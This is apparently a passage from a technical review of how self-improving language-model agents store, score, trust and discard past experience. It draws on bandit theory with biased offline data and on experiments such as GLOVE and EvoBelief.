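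Here $s_i^{\text{then}}$ is the score on task $i$ just after the agent learned it, and $s_i^{\text{end}}$ is the score after it learned all $N$ tasks. A negative value means later entries interfered.

Synapse, which retrieves raw runs by similarity, solved 48.5% of ALFWorld tasks with GPT-4o-mini when its store held only ALFWorld runs, and 44.8% when the store held runs from all environments. Averaged over all tasks, its backward transfer was −7.0%, compared with −8.5% for AutoSkill, which writes skills from one unsorted pool of runs, and +5.7% for LifeMem.

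LifeMem groups runs by workflow, the sequence of steps behind them. For each new run, it looks up the four most similar stored runs, and a model decides whether the new run belongs in one of their groups or needs its own. A group splits when it has more than 50 runs and their vectors point in sufficiently different directions. A model then writes one skill per group. During a task, the agent gets similar runs from the same environment and the skills written for those runs' groups. The skills can draw on runs from other environments, but the example commands come only from the current one.

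That last restriction seems to matter more than the grouping. With GPT-4o-mini, Synapse averaged 39.2 across all tasks and LifeMem averaged 44.1. LifeMem still averaged 42.8 without its skills, using only runs from the same environment. It kept about three quarters of its improvement over Synapse, so a harness that only labels each run with its environment might achieve much of that improvement.

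Task order also mattered. When tasks arrived in random order, LifeMem's average fell to 39.6, almost the same as Synapse's 39.2. Adding new runs only in batches of five of the same kind raised it to 41.6. These runs came from existing training data and GPT-4.1, not from the agents being tested, so the experiment shows the effect of clutter but not of agents copying their own mistakes.

### Why is it hard to tell which entries help?

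An obvious way to clean up a knowledge base is to score each entry by how often the agent succeeds after retrieving it. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, analyses a simple version called Memory Worth:

$$\mathrm{MW}(m) = \frac{\text{successful runs that retrieved } m}{\text{all runs that retrieved } m}$$

In a simulation with 100 entries of known value, each run retrieved eight at random, and its chance of success was roughly their average value. After 10,000 runs, Memory Worth ranked the entries close to their true order, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

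The score breaks down when entries travel together. Simsek paired a useful entry, worth 0.90, with a nearly useless one, worth 0.05, and always retrieved both. Both ended up with a score of about 0.49. This follows from the set-up, because the other six entries are worth 0.5 on average:

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.05 + 6 \times 0.5}{8} \approx 0.49$$

The useless entry gets the same credit as the useful one because both appeared in the same successful runs. Simsek found that the scores separated meaningfully only when the useful entry appeared without its partner in about 30% of runs. Even then, the same arithmetic gives a gap of less than 0.02. If the useful entry always appears alone, its expected score is only 0.55. The score measures the success of whole runs, which still include the other seven entries, so more runs would not raise it to 0.90, contrary to Simsek's suggestion.

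Task difficulty can distort the score even more. When Simsek made a group of valuable specialist entries appear only on hard tasks, the correlation between score and true value fell to −0.33, so better entries tended to rank lower. Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation to just +0.14.

Memory Worth detected an outdated fact in a test with real sentences and embedding search, lowering its score from about 0.97 to 0.17 after the questions changed. But a useful Python tip and an unhelpful one on a similar topic ended with the same score, 0.77, because searches kept returning them together. A script judged success by matching keywords, so no agent had to act on the entries.

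A more basic problem comes from always retrieving the same number of entries. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that what any entry is worth can't be determined from a log of such runs, however long. Suppose every run retrieves two entries and the agent succeeds 40% of the time. Every run in the log is consistent with an agent that would succeed 20% of the time with no entries and gains 10 percentage points from each, but also with one that would succeed 60% of the time with no entries and loses 10 points from each.

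In this simple additive model, the log can still show that one entry is better than another, which is why Simsek's simulation could rank them, but it can't show whether either is better than an empty prompt. An agent could therefore suffer negative transfer for thousands of runs without any sign of it in its log.

The remedy is to vary what the harness retrieves. Behnam's method changes the number of entries from run to run and sometimes includes relevant ones that it has rarely used. It also merges entries that always appear together. On a pooled set of HotpotQA questions, the share of entries whose value could be worked out rose from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on HotpotQA but rose by 2.7 points on another benchmark, LoCoMo. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by restoring a saved state and trying again without the entry, but an agent on a live website usually can't do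 that.

### How good does the success signal have to be?

A small model shows why the verdict on each run matters so much. Suppose the agent copies a retrieved record with probability $c$ and otherwise works alone, succeeding with probability $p$. Copying a correct record succeeds and copying a wrong one fails. If a share $g$ of the records is correct, the agent's success rate is

$$s = c\,g + (1 - c)\,p$$

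A judge lets a share $a$ of successful runs and a share $b$ of failed runs into the store. Once the agent's own runs make up nearly all of the store,

$$g = \frac{a\,s}{a\,s + b\,(1 - s)}$$

The table solves these equations for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time alone and copies half the time.

| Judge | Good runs stored | Bad runs stored | Long-run success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 70% |
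| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| Stores everything | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Prefers bad runs | 50% | 90% | 29% |

In this model, the loop improves the agent if the judge accepts good runs more often than bad ones, and harms it if the judge accepts them less often. Without selection, the agent's success rate drifts back to what it would be without the knowledge base, even if the initial records were perfect. This resembles what happened to the driving agent. The model leaves out the benefit of covering new kinds of task, which may be what helped the hospital agent.

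An agent that grades its own runs can come close to preferring bad ones on tasks where its wrong answers look right to it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that agents gave inflated scores to wrong runs and then relied on those runs most. A more capable judge was right more often, but its mistakes still overlapped with the agent's. The researchers argue that a useful check has to fail in different ways from the agent, as running the code or looking up a fact does.

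The damage was limited in their main test, which involved writing database queries. Self-graded memory still raised the agent's score from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%, but the agent reached 56.9% when the researchers lowered the scores of suspicious records, without using the correct answers.

Memory usually helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, possibly because ALFWorld and WebShop report whether a task succeeded. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) also had agents reuse only their successful runs, and reports a gain equivalent to allowing two or three attempts per task. In SkillsBench, by contrast, agents wrote their own skills before attempting the task, so they had no success signal to draw on, and they scored lower with those skills than with none.

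If the signal is uncertain, a strict judge is probably safer than a lenient one. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that wrongly failing an answer only leads to a retry, while wrongly passing one delivers a mistake. The difference is larger in a knowledge base because the agent may copy that mistake many times.

Even agents that judged their own steps accurately didn't reliably improve at the next test in *S3Gym* (2026). A verdict records that a run failed, but the agent still has to work out why. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) uses visual puzzles where an early mistake can make a level impossible to finish. In all 24 summaries written after such failures, the agents blamed the execution or missing observations, for instance a click that hadn't registered. They never identified the real cause, which was that they had run out of free holes, and in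 15 summaries they recommended carrying on with the failed plan in the next attempt. The agents then retried the levels 126 times under various memory conditions without finishing one, and 79% of the retries ended in exactly the same dead end.

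## How far can stored knowledge be trusted when the size of the mismatch is unknown?

Careful judging and filtering can make a knowledge base accurate about the environment it came from, but they can't show whether the next environment works the same way. Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a decision-maker has old data about several options and doesn't know how much the options have changed since. Here, researchers can prove what any method can and can't achieve.

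### Bandits, regret and UCB

Researchers call this setting a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The decision-maker chooses one of several options, receives a noisy reward, and repeats this $T$ times. Each option has a fixed average reward that the decision-maker doesn't know, and choosing one option has no effect on the others. For example, an agent might convert thousands of files, choosing between two tools for each file and getting a quality score after each conversion.

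Regret measures how much reward the decision-maker loses by not always choosing the best option:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(A_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the option chosen at step $t$, and $\Delta(a)$ is the gap between the best option's average reward and that of option $a$. If one tool averages 0.7 and the other 0.5, each use of the worse tool adds 0.2 to the regret, so using it for 30 files gives a regret of 6. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to use both tools to find out which is better.

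A standard method for keeping regret low is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It gives each option a score and always chooses the option with the highest one:

$$\text{UCB}_t(a) = \hat{R}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2t/\delta_t)}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_t(a)$ is the option's average reward so far, $N_t(a)$ is how often the decision-maker has chosen it, and $\delta_t$ is a small allowed probability of error. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the option is tried more, so an option can score high either because it has done well or because little is known about it.

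UCB's regret grows no faster than the sum of $\log T / \Delta(a)$ over the worse options. This growth is slow, since increasing the number of choices made, $T$, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles $\log T$.

If old data come from exactly the same environment, a method can reduce its regret by adding them to the new data. With $T_S(a)$ old samples of option $a$, the regret bound for that option falls to about $\log T/\Delta(a) - T_S(a)\,\Delta(a)$, or to zero if that is negative. Ideally, a method would get this reduction when the old data still hold and do no worse than UCB when they don't.

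### Two worlds with the same records

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, proved that without some limit on how far old data can differ from the present, no method can both benefit from the data when they still hold and avoid being harmed by them when they don't. The proof compares a world where nothing has changed with one where the old data are the same but an option that used to be worse is now the best.

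For example, suppose an agent must choose between options A and B 10,000 times. Option A gives an average reward of 0.5 in both the unchanged and the changed world. Option B averaged 0.4 in the old records, and it still averages 0.4 in the unchanged world but 0.6 in the changed one. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

1. In the unchanged world, every try of B costs 0.1. A method that relies on the old records might try B only 25 times on average, for a total cost of 2.5.
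2. In the changed world, the method has the same records, so it begins in the same way. After 25 tries, its estimate of B's average has a standard error of 0.2, which is as large as the difference between 0.4 and 0.6. It often can't tell which world it is in.
3. A standard inequality makes this exact. Take the probability that the method chooses B more than half the time in the unchanged world, and the probability that it fails to do so in the changed world. With an average of $n$ tries of B in the unchanged world, these two probabilities must add up to at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.02n}$, which is 0.30 when $n$ is 25.
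4. The first probability is at most 0.005, because a method that averages 25 tries can't often make more than 5,000. The second must therefore be at least 0.298. Each such failure costs at least 500, so the expected loss in the changed world is at least 149.

| Average tries of B in the unchanged world | Loss in the unchanged world | Loss in the changed world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 2.5 | at least 149 |
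| 100 | 10 | at least 24 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are minimums, and real methods could lose far more. Even unlimited old data wouldn't help, because the records are the same in both worlds. Only new tries of B can distinguish the two worlds, and the method was meant to reduce the number of those tries.

Cheung and Lyu describe formally how these losses grow with $T$. They let the gap between the options shrink as $T^{-\beta}$, for some $\beta$ between 0 and ½, so that the problem stays hard as the number of choices rises. UCB's regret then grows as $T^{\beta}\log T$. Any method that achieves a smaller power of $T$ in the unchanged world must have regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$ in some changed world. With $\beta = 1/4$, a method whose regret grows as a smaller power than $T^{1/4}$ in the unchanged world has regret of order $T^{3/4}$ in some changed world.

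*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) uses a similar pair of worlds to prove that the same obstacle exists when the aim is only to identify the best option, regardless of the rewards along the way.

Old data can still be useful despite this result. A method that assumes the world hasn't changed will do well if the assumption is right, but there can be no guarantee that the assumption won't hurt performance if it is wrong.

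### MIN-UCB: using old data with an allowance for bias

The way out is to supply the missing information. Cheung and Lyu assume that the decision-maker knows a number $V(a)$ for each option, and that the option's average reward has changed by no more than this since the old data were collected. Their method, MIN-UCB, calculates two optimistic scores for each option. One is the ordinary UCB score from new data alone. The other pools the old and new data and adds an allowance for bias:

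$$\text{UCB}^S_t(a) = \frac{N_t \hat{R}_t + T_S \hat{X}}{N_t + T_S} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2t/\delta_t)}{N_t + T_S}} + \frac{T_S}{N_t + T_S}\,V$$

$\hat{X}$ is the average of the old samples, and all the quantities on the right refer to option $a$. The first term is the pooled average. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which is smaller than before because there are more samples. The third allows for the old samples being off by as much as $V$, in proportion to their share of the pool. MIN-UCB takes the lower of the two scores for each option, then chooses the option for which this value is highest.

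Suppose an option has 100 old samples averaging 0.8 and 4 new ones averaging 0.3, and that $2\log(2t/\delta_t)$ is 16.

| Data | Average | Uncertainty bonus | Bias allowance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 0.30 | 2.00 | none | 2.30 |
| Pooled, $V = 0.1$ | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| Pooled, $V = 2$ | 0.78 | 0.39 | 1.92 | 3.10 |

(The parts are rounded, so they may not add up exactly.) If the option could have changed by at most 0.1, the pooled score is lower than the score from new data alone, so MIN-UCB uses the pooled score. If the option could have changed by as much as 2, the pooled score is higher, so MIN-UCB ignores the old samples. The switch happens when this limit, $V$, is about 1.17.

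The old samples have a higher average than the new ones, but using them lowers the option's score from 2.30 to 1.27 because they reduce uncertainty. With only four new samples, the option might still turn out to be excellent, so it would be worth trying again. Adding a hundred old samples that are nearly as informative as new ones mostly rules that out. If a second option had a score of 1.50, MIN-UCB would choose it, whereas plain UCB would go back to the first.

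Both scores are optimistic, so the lower one is the tighter estimate of how good the option could be. MIN-UCB therefore never does worse than UCB by more than a constant factor, provided that $V$ is valid.

The pooled score can mislead the decision-maker if $V$ is too small. Suppose the option's true average has risen to 1.6, the four new samples average 1.5, and the decision-maker still uses $V = 0.1$. The pooled score is then only 1.32, so an alternative that reliably yields 1.4 would look better, and the decision-maker could neglect the best option for a very long time. Adjusting $V$ as new data come in can't fix this, because the impossibility result rules out any method that does so successfully. $V$ has to be set from other information, such as a record of how much similar options have changed in the past.

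Cheung and Lyu tested this in simulations with four options, 10,000 choices and, in one set of runs, 10,000 old samples per option. With a small $V$, MIN-UCB had less regret than plain UCB. With a large $V$, it matched plain UCB, while two methods that always used the old data did worse. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated pricing decisions, where methods that trusted biased old data did worse than methods that started from nothing. A method that allowed for a bias 10% larger than the true one beat all the others. When its allowance was ten times too large, it did about as well as starting from nothing, so overestimating the mismatch wasted the old data but did no further damage.

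### Which old data are worth having

The saving from old data on a worse option $a$ is

$$\text{Saving}(a) = T_S(a)\,\Delta(a)\,\max\left\{1 - \frac{\omega(a)}{\Delta(a)},\, 0\right\}^2$$

where $\omega(a)$ is $V(a)$ plus the old average minus the current one. Suppose an option is worse than the best by 0.5, and $V$ is 0.1. If the option hasn't changed, $\omega$ is 0.1 and the last factor is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so in this bound 100 old samples do the work of 64 new ones. If the old data overrate the option by 0.1, they do the work of only 36. If they underrate it by 0.1, they count in full. Pessimistic records about a bad option are useful even when they are wrong, because they lead the decision-maker away from it sooner.

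Old data stops helping once its possible error $\omega$ reaches the gap $\Delta$ between the options. Data with a possible error of 0.3 can help to rule out an option that is worse by 0.5, but not one that is worse by 0.2. Records therefore need to be more accurate when the alternatives are closer. A rough note that one tool fails on most files may stay true through many software updates, but a note that it is 2% slower than another tool probably won't.

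The formula also covers only the worse options. MIN-UCB gains nothing comparable from old data about the best option, because it uses the lower of two scores, which can never exceed that option's ordinary UCB score. This matters for knowledge bases that keep only successful runs. If those runs all used the best approach, they contain little of the evidence about what not to do that MIN-UCB would use. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that benefits from old data about both the best and the worse options, but it also needs a known limit on the bias.

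Knowing the total size of the mismatch may not be enough either. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) considers options described by several features, and constructs three cases that share the same old data but differ in which parts of it still hold. A method given only the overall size of the change can't determine which parts to keep. Similarly, an agent might know that a website has had a minor redesign but not whether the checkout button or the search box has moved.

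### When a wrong prior never gets corrected

UCB treats every option it knows little about as promising. Thompson sampling, the other standard approach, starts from a prior in the strict Bayesian sense. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws one possible version of the world at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. It chooses the option that would be best in that version.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after seeing the reward.

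Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that the option is best, given the prior and the data so far. This is efficient if the prior is good, because the method spends few tries on options that the prior nearly rules out. But an option that it never tries produces no data, so a mistaken belief about that option can persist.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prior assigns risky options a probability of $1/T^2$ of being good, where $T$ is the number of choices. With 1,000 choices, that is one in a million, and the chance of trying such an option even once is at most about one in a thousand. The decision-maker earns about ½ per choice when ¾ was possible. The loss per choice doesn't shrink as the number of choices grows, because choosing the familiar option gives no information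 about the others.

This seems to contradict older theorems, which guarantee that Thompson sampling eventually overcomes any prior that gives the truth some probability. Cai and colleagues explain that the older theorems fix the prior and then let the number of choices grow. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million does get tested, after something like a million choices. In the harmful cases, the prior probability of the truth is too small for the number of choices available. An agent limited to 50 actions can be in this position even with a fairly moderate prior.

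Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyzed how regret depends on the prior when there are two options and two possible worlds. If the prior gives the true world a small probability $p$, the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T/p}$. If $p$ is large, it grows as $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$. Raising confidence in one world from 99% to 99.9% therefore cuts the worst-case regret by a factor of about three if that world is the true one, and multiplies it by about three if it isn't.

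Small errors in the prior do limited harm over short tasks. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong prior costs Thompson sampling at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon$$

in total reward over $H$ choices, compared with using the right prior. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the two priors, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For 10 choices and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. For 50 choices, the formula gives 50, which is no limit at all, since 50 is the most the decision-maker could earn. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor for the worst priors.

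### How strong should a prior be?

The harm from a wrong prior depends on how much evidence it takes to overrule it. A convenient way to express this is to treat the prior as a number of imaginary earlier observations, $n_0$, with an average of $m_0$. After $n$ real observations averaging $m$, the estimate is

$$\frac{n_0 m_0 + n m}{n_0 + n}$$

Suppose the prior average is 0.8 and ten real tries average 0.3. If the prior is worth 10 observations, the estimate falls to 0.55. If it is worth 1,000, the estimate falls only to 0.795.

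In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) measured the effect of a prior's quality and strength. The system sends each incoming prompt to one of three language models and learns from the quality of the answers. Its prior comes from earlier prompts and scores. The test used 1,824 new prompts and repeated each condition 20 times. For the inverted prior, Taberner-Miller swapped the scores of the best and worst models, so the system initially ranked the worst model as the best. The table shows the median total regret, which was 78.2 for a version without a prior.

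| Prior | Worth 10 observations | Worth 100 | Worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Inverted | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

A stronger prior helped more when accurate and hurt more when inverted. The weakest prior gave over half of the best improvement (13.0 of 22.7) and did no harm at the median when inverted. If the medians are treated as averages, a prior equivalent to 1,000 observations would help on average only if it had at least a 56% chance of being accurate rather than inverted. For a prior equivalent to 100 observations, the threshold is 42%.

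Priors that were narrow but not wrong did no harm. One came only from school-level maths problems, on which all three models do well, so it gave almost no information about which model was best. Regret with this prior was still between 60.9 and 66.7. Taberner-Miller concludes that a prior is worse than none only if it ranks the models wrongly. For an agent, the equivalent of a wrong prior would be an entry for the opposite goal, such as heating a mug that should be cooled, rather than an unrelated entry.

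The comparison with no prior is not entirely fair because the version without a prior also had a higher exploration setting, so some of its regret may come from extra exploration. This could be why even an inverted prior worth 10 observations did no worse than no prior. The comparison between accurate and inverted priors doesn't have this problem, and the difference between them grows from 13 points for the weakest prior to 51 for the strongest.

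ParetoBandit also limits the damage from a bad prior with two features that Thompson sampling lacks, a UCB-style bonus for uncertainty and gradual forgetting. Forgetting alone reduces the prior to about 5% of its original weight after about 1,000 prompts, so an inverted prior causes a temporary loss, unlike the permanent one in Cai and colleagues' example.

### What carries over to language-model agents

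The central argument applies to any method that has only the old records and the results of its own choices, so in a true bandit problem it holds for more capable language models too. If two environments would have produced the same entry, the agent can't tell from the entry which one it is in. The entry's past success doesn't help either, because it all came before the change.

The advice about how strong to make a prior probably carries over as well. A weak prior that affects only the first few choices does little harm if it is wrong, like a bad tip about where to look first. A strong prior can work like advice that rules options out, and the harm from a wrong one has no natural limit.

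The numbers do not carry over to agents, partly because agents face sequences of states. In a bandit problem, every option is still available after a mistake, but an agent's mistake can change what it can do next or end the task, as a wrong "focus on" command does in ScienceWorld. Some evidence suggests that old data cause the same kind of trouble in sequences. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) tested learners in a small grid world where actions succeeded 95% of the time, using old data from versions where they succeeded between 85% and 15% of the time. One method that didn't properly allow for the bias could become much worse when given 1,000 old samples, while a method that did allow for it improved with more data. These were still small worlds with numerical records, very different from a command line or a website.

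Environments can also be easier than a bandit problem. UCB needs many tries because rewards are noisy, but many simulators in this field respond the same way every time. Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coins, one fair and one that always lands on the same, unknown side. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, but only the second coin's later tosses can be predicted from that result. An outdated command in ALFWorld is like the second coin because it fails every time, so one failure would be enough to identify it if the simulator's reply gave the reason.

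Language models also don't weigh retrieved text by Bayes' rule. A developer can set a prior in ParetoBandit to be worth 10 observations, but can't set the weight of a sentence in a prompt that way. Unrelated text doesn't always act like a harmless narrow prior, either. In the ScienceWorld tests by Ferraz and colleagues, several models did worse with stored runs of dissimilar tasks than with no stored runs.

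Text can serve as a proper prior if a system is built to use it that way. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict how readers would respond to a news article, based on its headline and the responses so far. Before each recommendation, the system generates a possible set of future responses for every article, recommends the article with the best set, and then discards the generated responses. This is a form of Thompson sampling. Generating only the next response and acting on it can fail badly, because a single prediction mixes ordinary randomness with uncertainty that more data would remove. But the guarantee for the full method depends on how well the model predicts responses in the current environment, so good predictions on old data don't protect the method against an unknown change.

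The most important difference is that an agent can often read signs that its environment has changed. In Cheung and Lyu's proof, the two worlds look identical until the decision-maker tries option B, but real environments often provide a version number, a date, a list of accepted commands or an error message that names the new option. An agent that sees "move" in the command list, and no "put", knows before its first action that part of the old entry is out of date. It also knows which part, which it could not learn from a single figure for the size of the mismatch. The impossibility result leaves out this kind of extra information, which can take the place of $V$.

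Signs of a change are not always visible. Nothing on the screen showed that the controls had reversed in the ARC-AGI-3 game, and a website can change what a button does without changing its label. Agents also overlook much of what they see, as Engländer and colleagues found when they left complete solutions in plain view. When there is no sign of a change, or the agent misses it, the agent is like the decision-maker with two possible worlds and cannot tell from its records which one it is in.

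## How can an agent test stored knowledge and drop what no longer holds?

When an agent can't see whether its environment has changed, it has to act and compare the result with its records. The bandit proof showed that no method can safely rely on old data without fresh tries or outside knowledge. The practical questions are how many tries a test needs, what to do with an entry that fails, and when a test takes more effort than it saves.

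### Comparing each result with the record

Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, treat every stored record as a guess about how the environment behaves now. A record consists of a state, the action the agent took there, and the outcome. GLOVE works alongside an existing memory system and does the following after each action:

1. It looks up earlier records with the same state and action. If there are none, there is nothing to check.
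2. It works out how often the new outcome $s'$ appears among those records. If the share is below a small threshold $\epsilon$, the outcome counts as a surprise:

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{hist}}(s' \mid s, a) < \epsilon$$

3. It counts surprises in a row for that state and action. An expected outcome resets the count to zero.
4. When the count reaches a set limit, it repeats the action $\alpha$ times from the same state and notes the outcomes.
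5. It deletes the old records for that state and action and stores the new outcomes instead.

Suppose ten records show that the cool command works at the fridge, but this fridge is broken. The reply "Nothing happens" appears in none of them, so GLOVE treats it as a surprise. After enough surprises in a row, GLOVE repeats the command, gets the same reply and replaces all ten records. This would end the loop in the earlier broken-fridge example, where the agent kept going back to the fridge because the stored frequencies never changed.

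The method depends on recognising when two states are the same. In a grid game, that means the same square, but two web pages are seldom identical. When Yin and Du made GLOVE ignore product attributes such as colour and size on WebShop pages, it treated different situations as the same and used 38.8 steps per episode on tests. When they included some of those attributes, it used 1.5 steps per episode, and the average reward rose from 0.41 to 0.68.

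### How many repeats are enough?

If an action has $K$ possible outcomes, this many repeats will estimate their probabilities to within a total error $r$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\alpha \ge \frac{2\,(K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{r^2}$$

The total error is the sum of the errors in all $K$ probabilities. For two outcomes, a total error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the formula gives

$$\frac{2\,(2 \times 0.693 + 2.996)}{0.04} \approx 219.1$$

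so the agent needs 220 repeats to know each probability to within 0.1. In a deterministic environment it needs only one, because the action always has the same outcome.

The bound is cautious, since the usual margin-of-error formula for opinion polls gives only about 97 tries for the same precision. That is still far more than most agents can make for one action, but noticing a change takes fewer tries than measuring the new probability. If a command used to work 90% of the time, three tries in a row would all fail by chance only once in a thousand sets of three. Yin and Du recommend starting with a few repeats and adding more only if the results stay inconsistent.

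### Results before and after a change

Yin and Du let agents build records in one version of an environment and then changed it twice. In WebShop, clicking "Buy Now" led to an advertisement page with several buttons, only one of which completed the purchase, and each change moved the correct button. In FrozenLake, a grid game where the player must avoid holes in the ice, each change moved the holes. The table shows success rates for GPT-4o over 20 episodes in each phase. MemoryBank is a memory system that gradually gives older records less weight.

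| Memory | WebShop: before | First change | Second change | FrozenLake: before | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Plain retrieval | 85% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain retrieval with GLOVE | 85% | 85% | 95% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| MemoryBank | 85% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 45% |
| MemoryBank with GLOVE | 100% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

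GLOVE restored nearly all of the lost performance. With GPT-4o, the agent without memory also failed after the changes, so outdated records were hardly worse than none. Llama 3.3 70B showed clearer negative transfer. After the first change in WebShop, it succeeded in half of the episodes without memory and in none with outdated records, while GLOVE raised its success rate to 95%.

These changes suit the method well because each one altered the visible result of a particular action. Yin and Du also swapped the values of two destinations in FrozenLake, a change that an agent could detect only from its score. After the swap, GPT-4o scored 50 with plain retrieval and 97.5 with GLOVE. Qwen3-30B stayed at 50 with either method.

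### The trap of the avoided action

A much simpler method keeps only the latest outcome of each action. With Qwen3-30B in FrozenLake, this worked as well as GLOVE after the first change, with 16 successes in 20 episodes. After the second change, it had no successes, while GLOVE had 15.

The first change had put a hole below a square on the agent's route, and the second removed it. The agent still had a record that moving down from that square led into a hole, so in 381 moves it never tried and never found out the way was clear. A Thompson sampler falls into the same trap when it never tries an option its prior has nearly ruled out. Erasing all records every 30 steps got the agent out of the trap but also destroyed good records, and the agent succeeded in only 5 of 20 episodes after the first change and 7 of 20 after the second.

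Yin and Du also gave each method the same 310 actions after the changes. GLOVE used 30 of them for tests and still completed 31 episodes, while the best of the simpler methods completed 18. They say GLOVE tests suspect records even when the agent avoids the action. But their printed algorithm starts a test only after the agent has taken the action and got an unexpected result, so it's unclear how an avoided action would get tested.

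### Actions that can't be repeated

An agent can't repeat some actions, such as sending a payment, just to test the result. For these actions, GLOVE hides the contradicted records from retrieval and waits until the agent meets the same situation again in its ordinary work. It can also use evidence from a safe copy of the environment or from later feedback. In FrozenLake, the agent recovered this way from the first change at episode 32 and from the second at episode 54, compared with episodes 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions.

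Waiting is therefore slower but workable. It doesn't prevent the first mistake, because GLOVE has no evidence against a record until an action has gone wrong.

### Rules that need independent support

GLOVE's records each cover one situation, so learning that one fridge is broken tells the agent nothing about others. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, use more general rules of the form

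$$C \wedge A \Rightarrow Y$$

which means that if condition $C$ holds, doing $A$ produces $Y$. One rule that their system learned in ALFWorld is that if the agent is holding an object and standing at the open fridge, the cool command makes the object cool.

A rule goes through several stages:

1. **Proposal.** The model predicts the result of each action. If the prediction is wrong, or if something unknown would affect the next decision, EvoBelief proposes one or more rules that could explain it.
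2. **Testing.** It checks the proposed rules against later events. It can also run an experiment, but only if the answer could change what the agent does. It decides beforehand which results would support or contradict the rule. If the condition didn't hold or the result was unclear, the test doesn't count either way.
3. **Approval.** A rule can guide actions only after it has held for at least two different objects in at least two different episodes. At least one of these cases must be independent of any decision the rule influenced.
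4. **Narrowing or removal.** After a counterexample, EvoBelief limits the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule can no longer guide actions, although new support can restore it. Repeated counterexamples that leave no support retire it.

When agents fill their own knowledge base, a copied run can look like a second confirmation. The independence requirement addresses this problem. If an agent succeeds because it followed a rule, EvoBelief doesn't count that success as new independent support for the rule.

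A program uses the approved rules to predict what each action would do, and it can replace the action the model chose. The model itself is not shown the rules. In one ALFWorld run, Claude Haiku 4.5, using only its built-in knowledge, tried to cool a mug while at a countertop. The environment returned "Nothing happens", and the agent did not recover within the limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had learned the cooling rule from earlier tasks with bread and lettuce, so it sent the agent to the fridge first, and the agent finished in ten decisions.

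### A key that stops working

Wang and colleagues tested how the system handles drift in MiniGrid. The agent had 24 steps to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. A blue key opened the door for the first 20 episodes and, after an unannounced switch, a green key opened it for the next 20. A red key matched the colour of the door but never worked.

Two versions of the game had further strange rules. In one, the agent could lift the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In the other, the key unlocked the door but didn't open it, and the agent had to put the key down before opening the door. The table gives Haiku 4.5's success rates before and after the switch, each over 60 episodes. WorldEvolver is an earlier system that updates its knowledge after wrong predictions.

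| Version | Built-in knowledge only | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48.3% → 50.0% | 20.0% → 26.7% | 83.3% → 78.3% |
| Door must be shut to lift the box | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 61.7% → 95.0% |
| Door needs a separate opening step | 1.7% → 0% | 6.7% → 16.7% | 78.3% → 81.7% |

EvoBelief did better after the switch in the second version, probably because it had already learned how to lift the box and only had to find the new key. In one series of episodes, the old key rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. The agent succeeded again from episode 24, and a rule for the green key was approved in episode 26.

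The zeros in the table are partly due to the design of the games. Wang and colleagues chose rules that contradict what a model would predict, and an agent is unlikely to discover them by luck in 24 steps. EvoBelief still led by about 30 points in the first version, which is a fairer comparison.

### Which parts of EvoBelief matter?

The researchers removed one part at a time in the two stranger versions. Without experiments, success fell from 79.2% to 0.4%, because the important rules never gained independent support. It fell to the same level when the agent planned without any learned rules.

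On a separate set of episodes, the full system succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% when it learned rules but never acted on them. Much of the benefit therefore came from running the experiments, which could leave the agent one or two moves from the goal.

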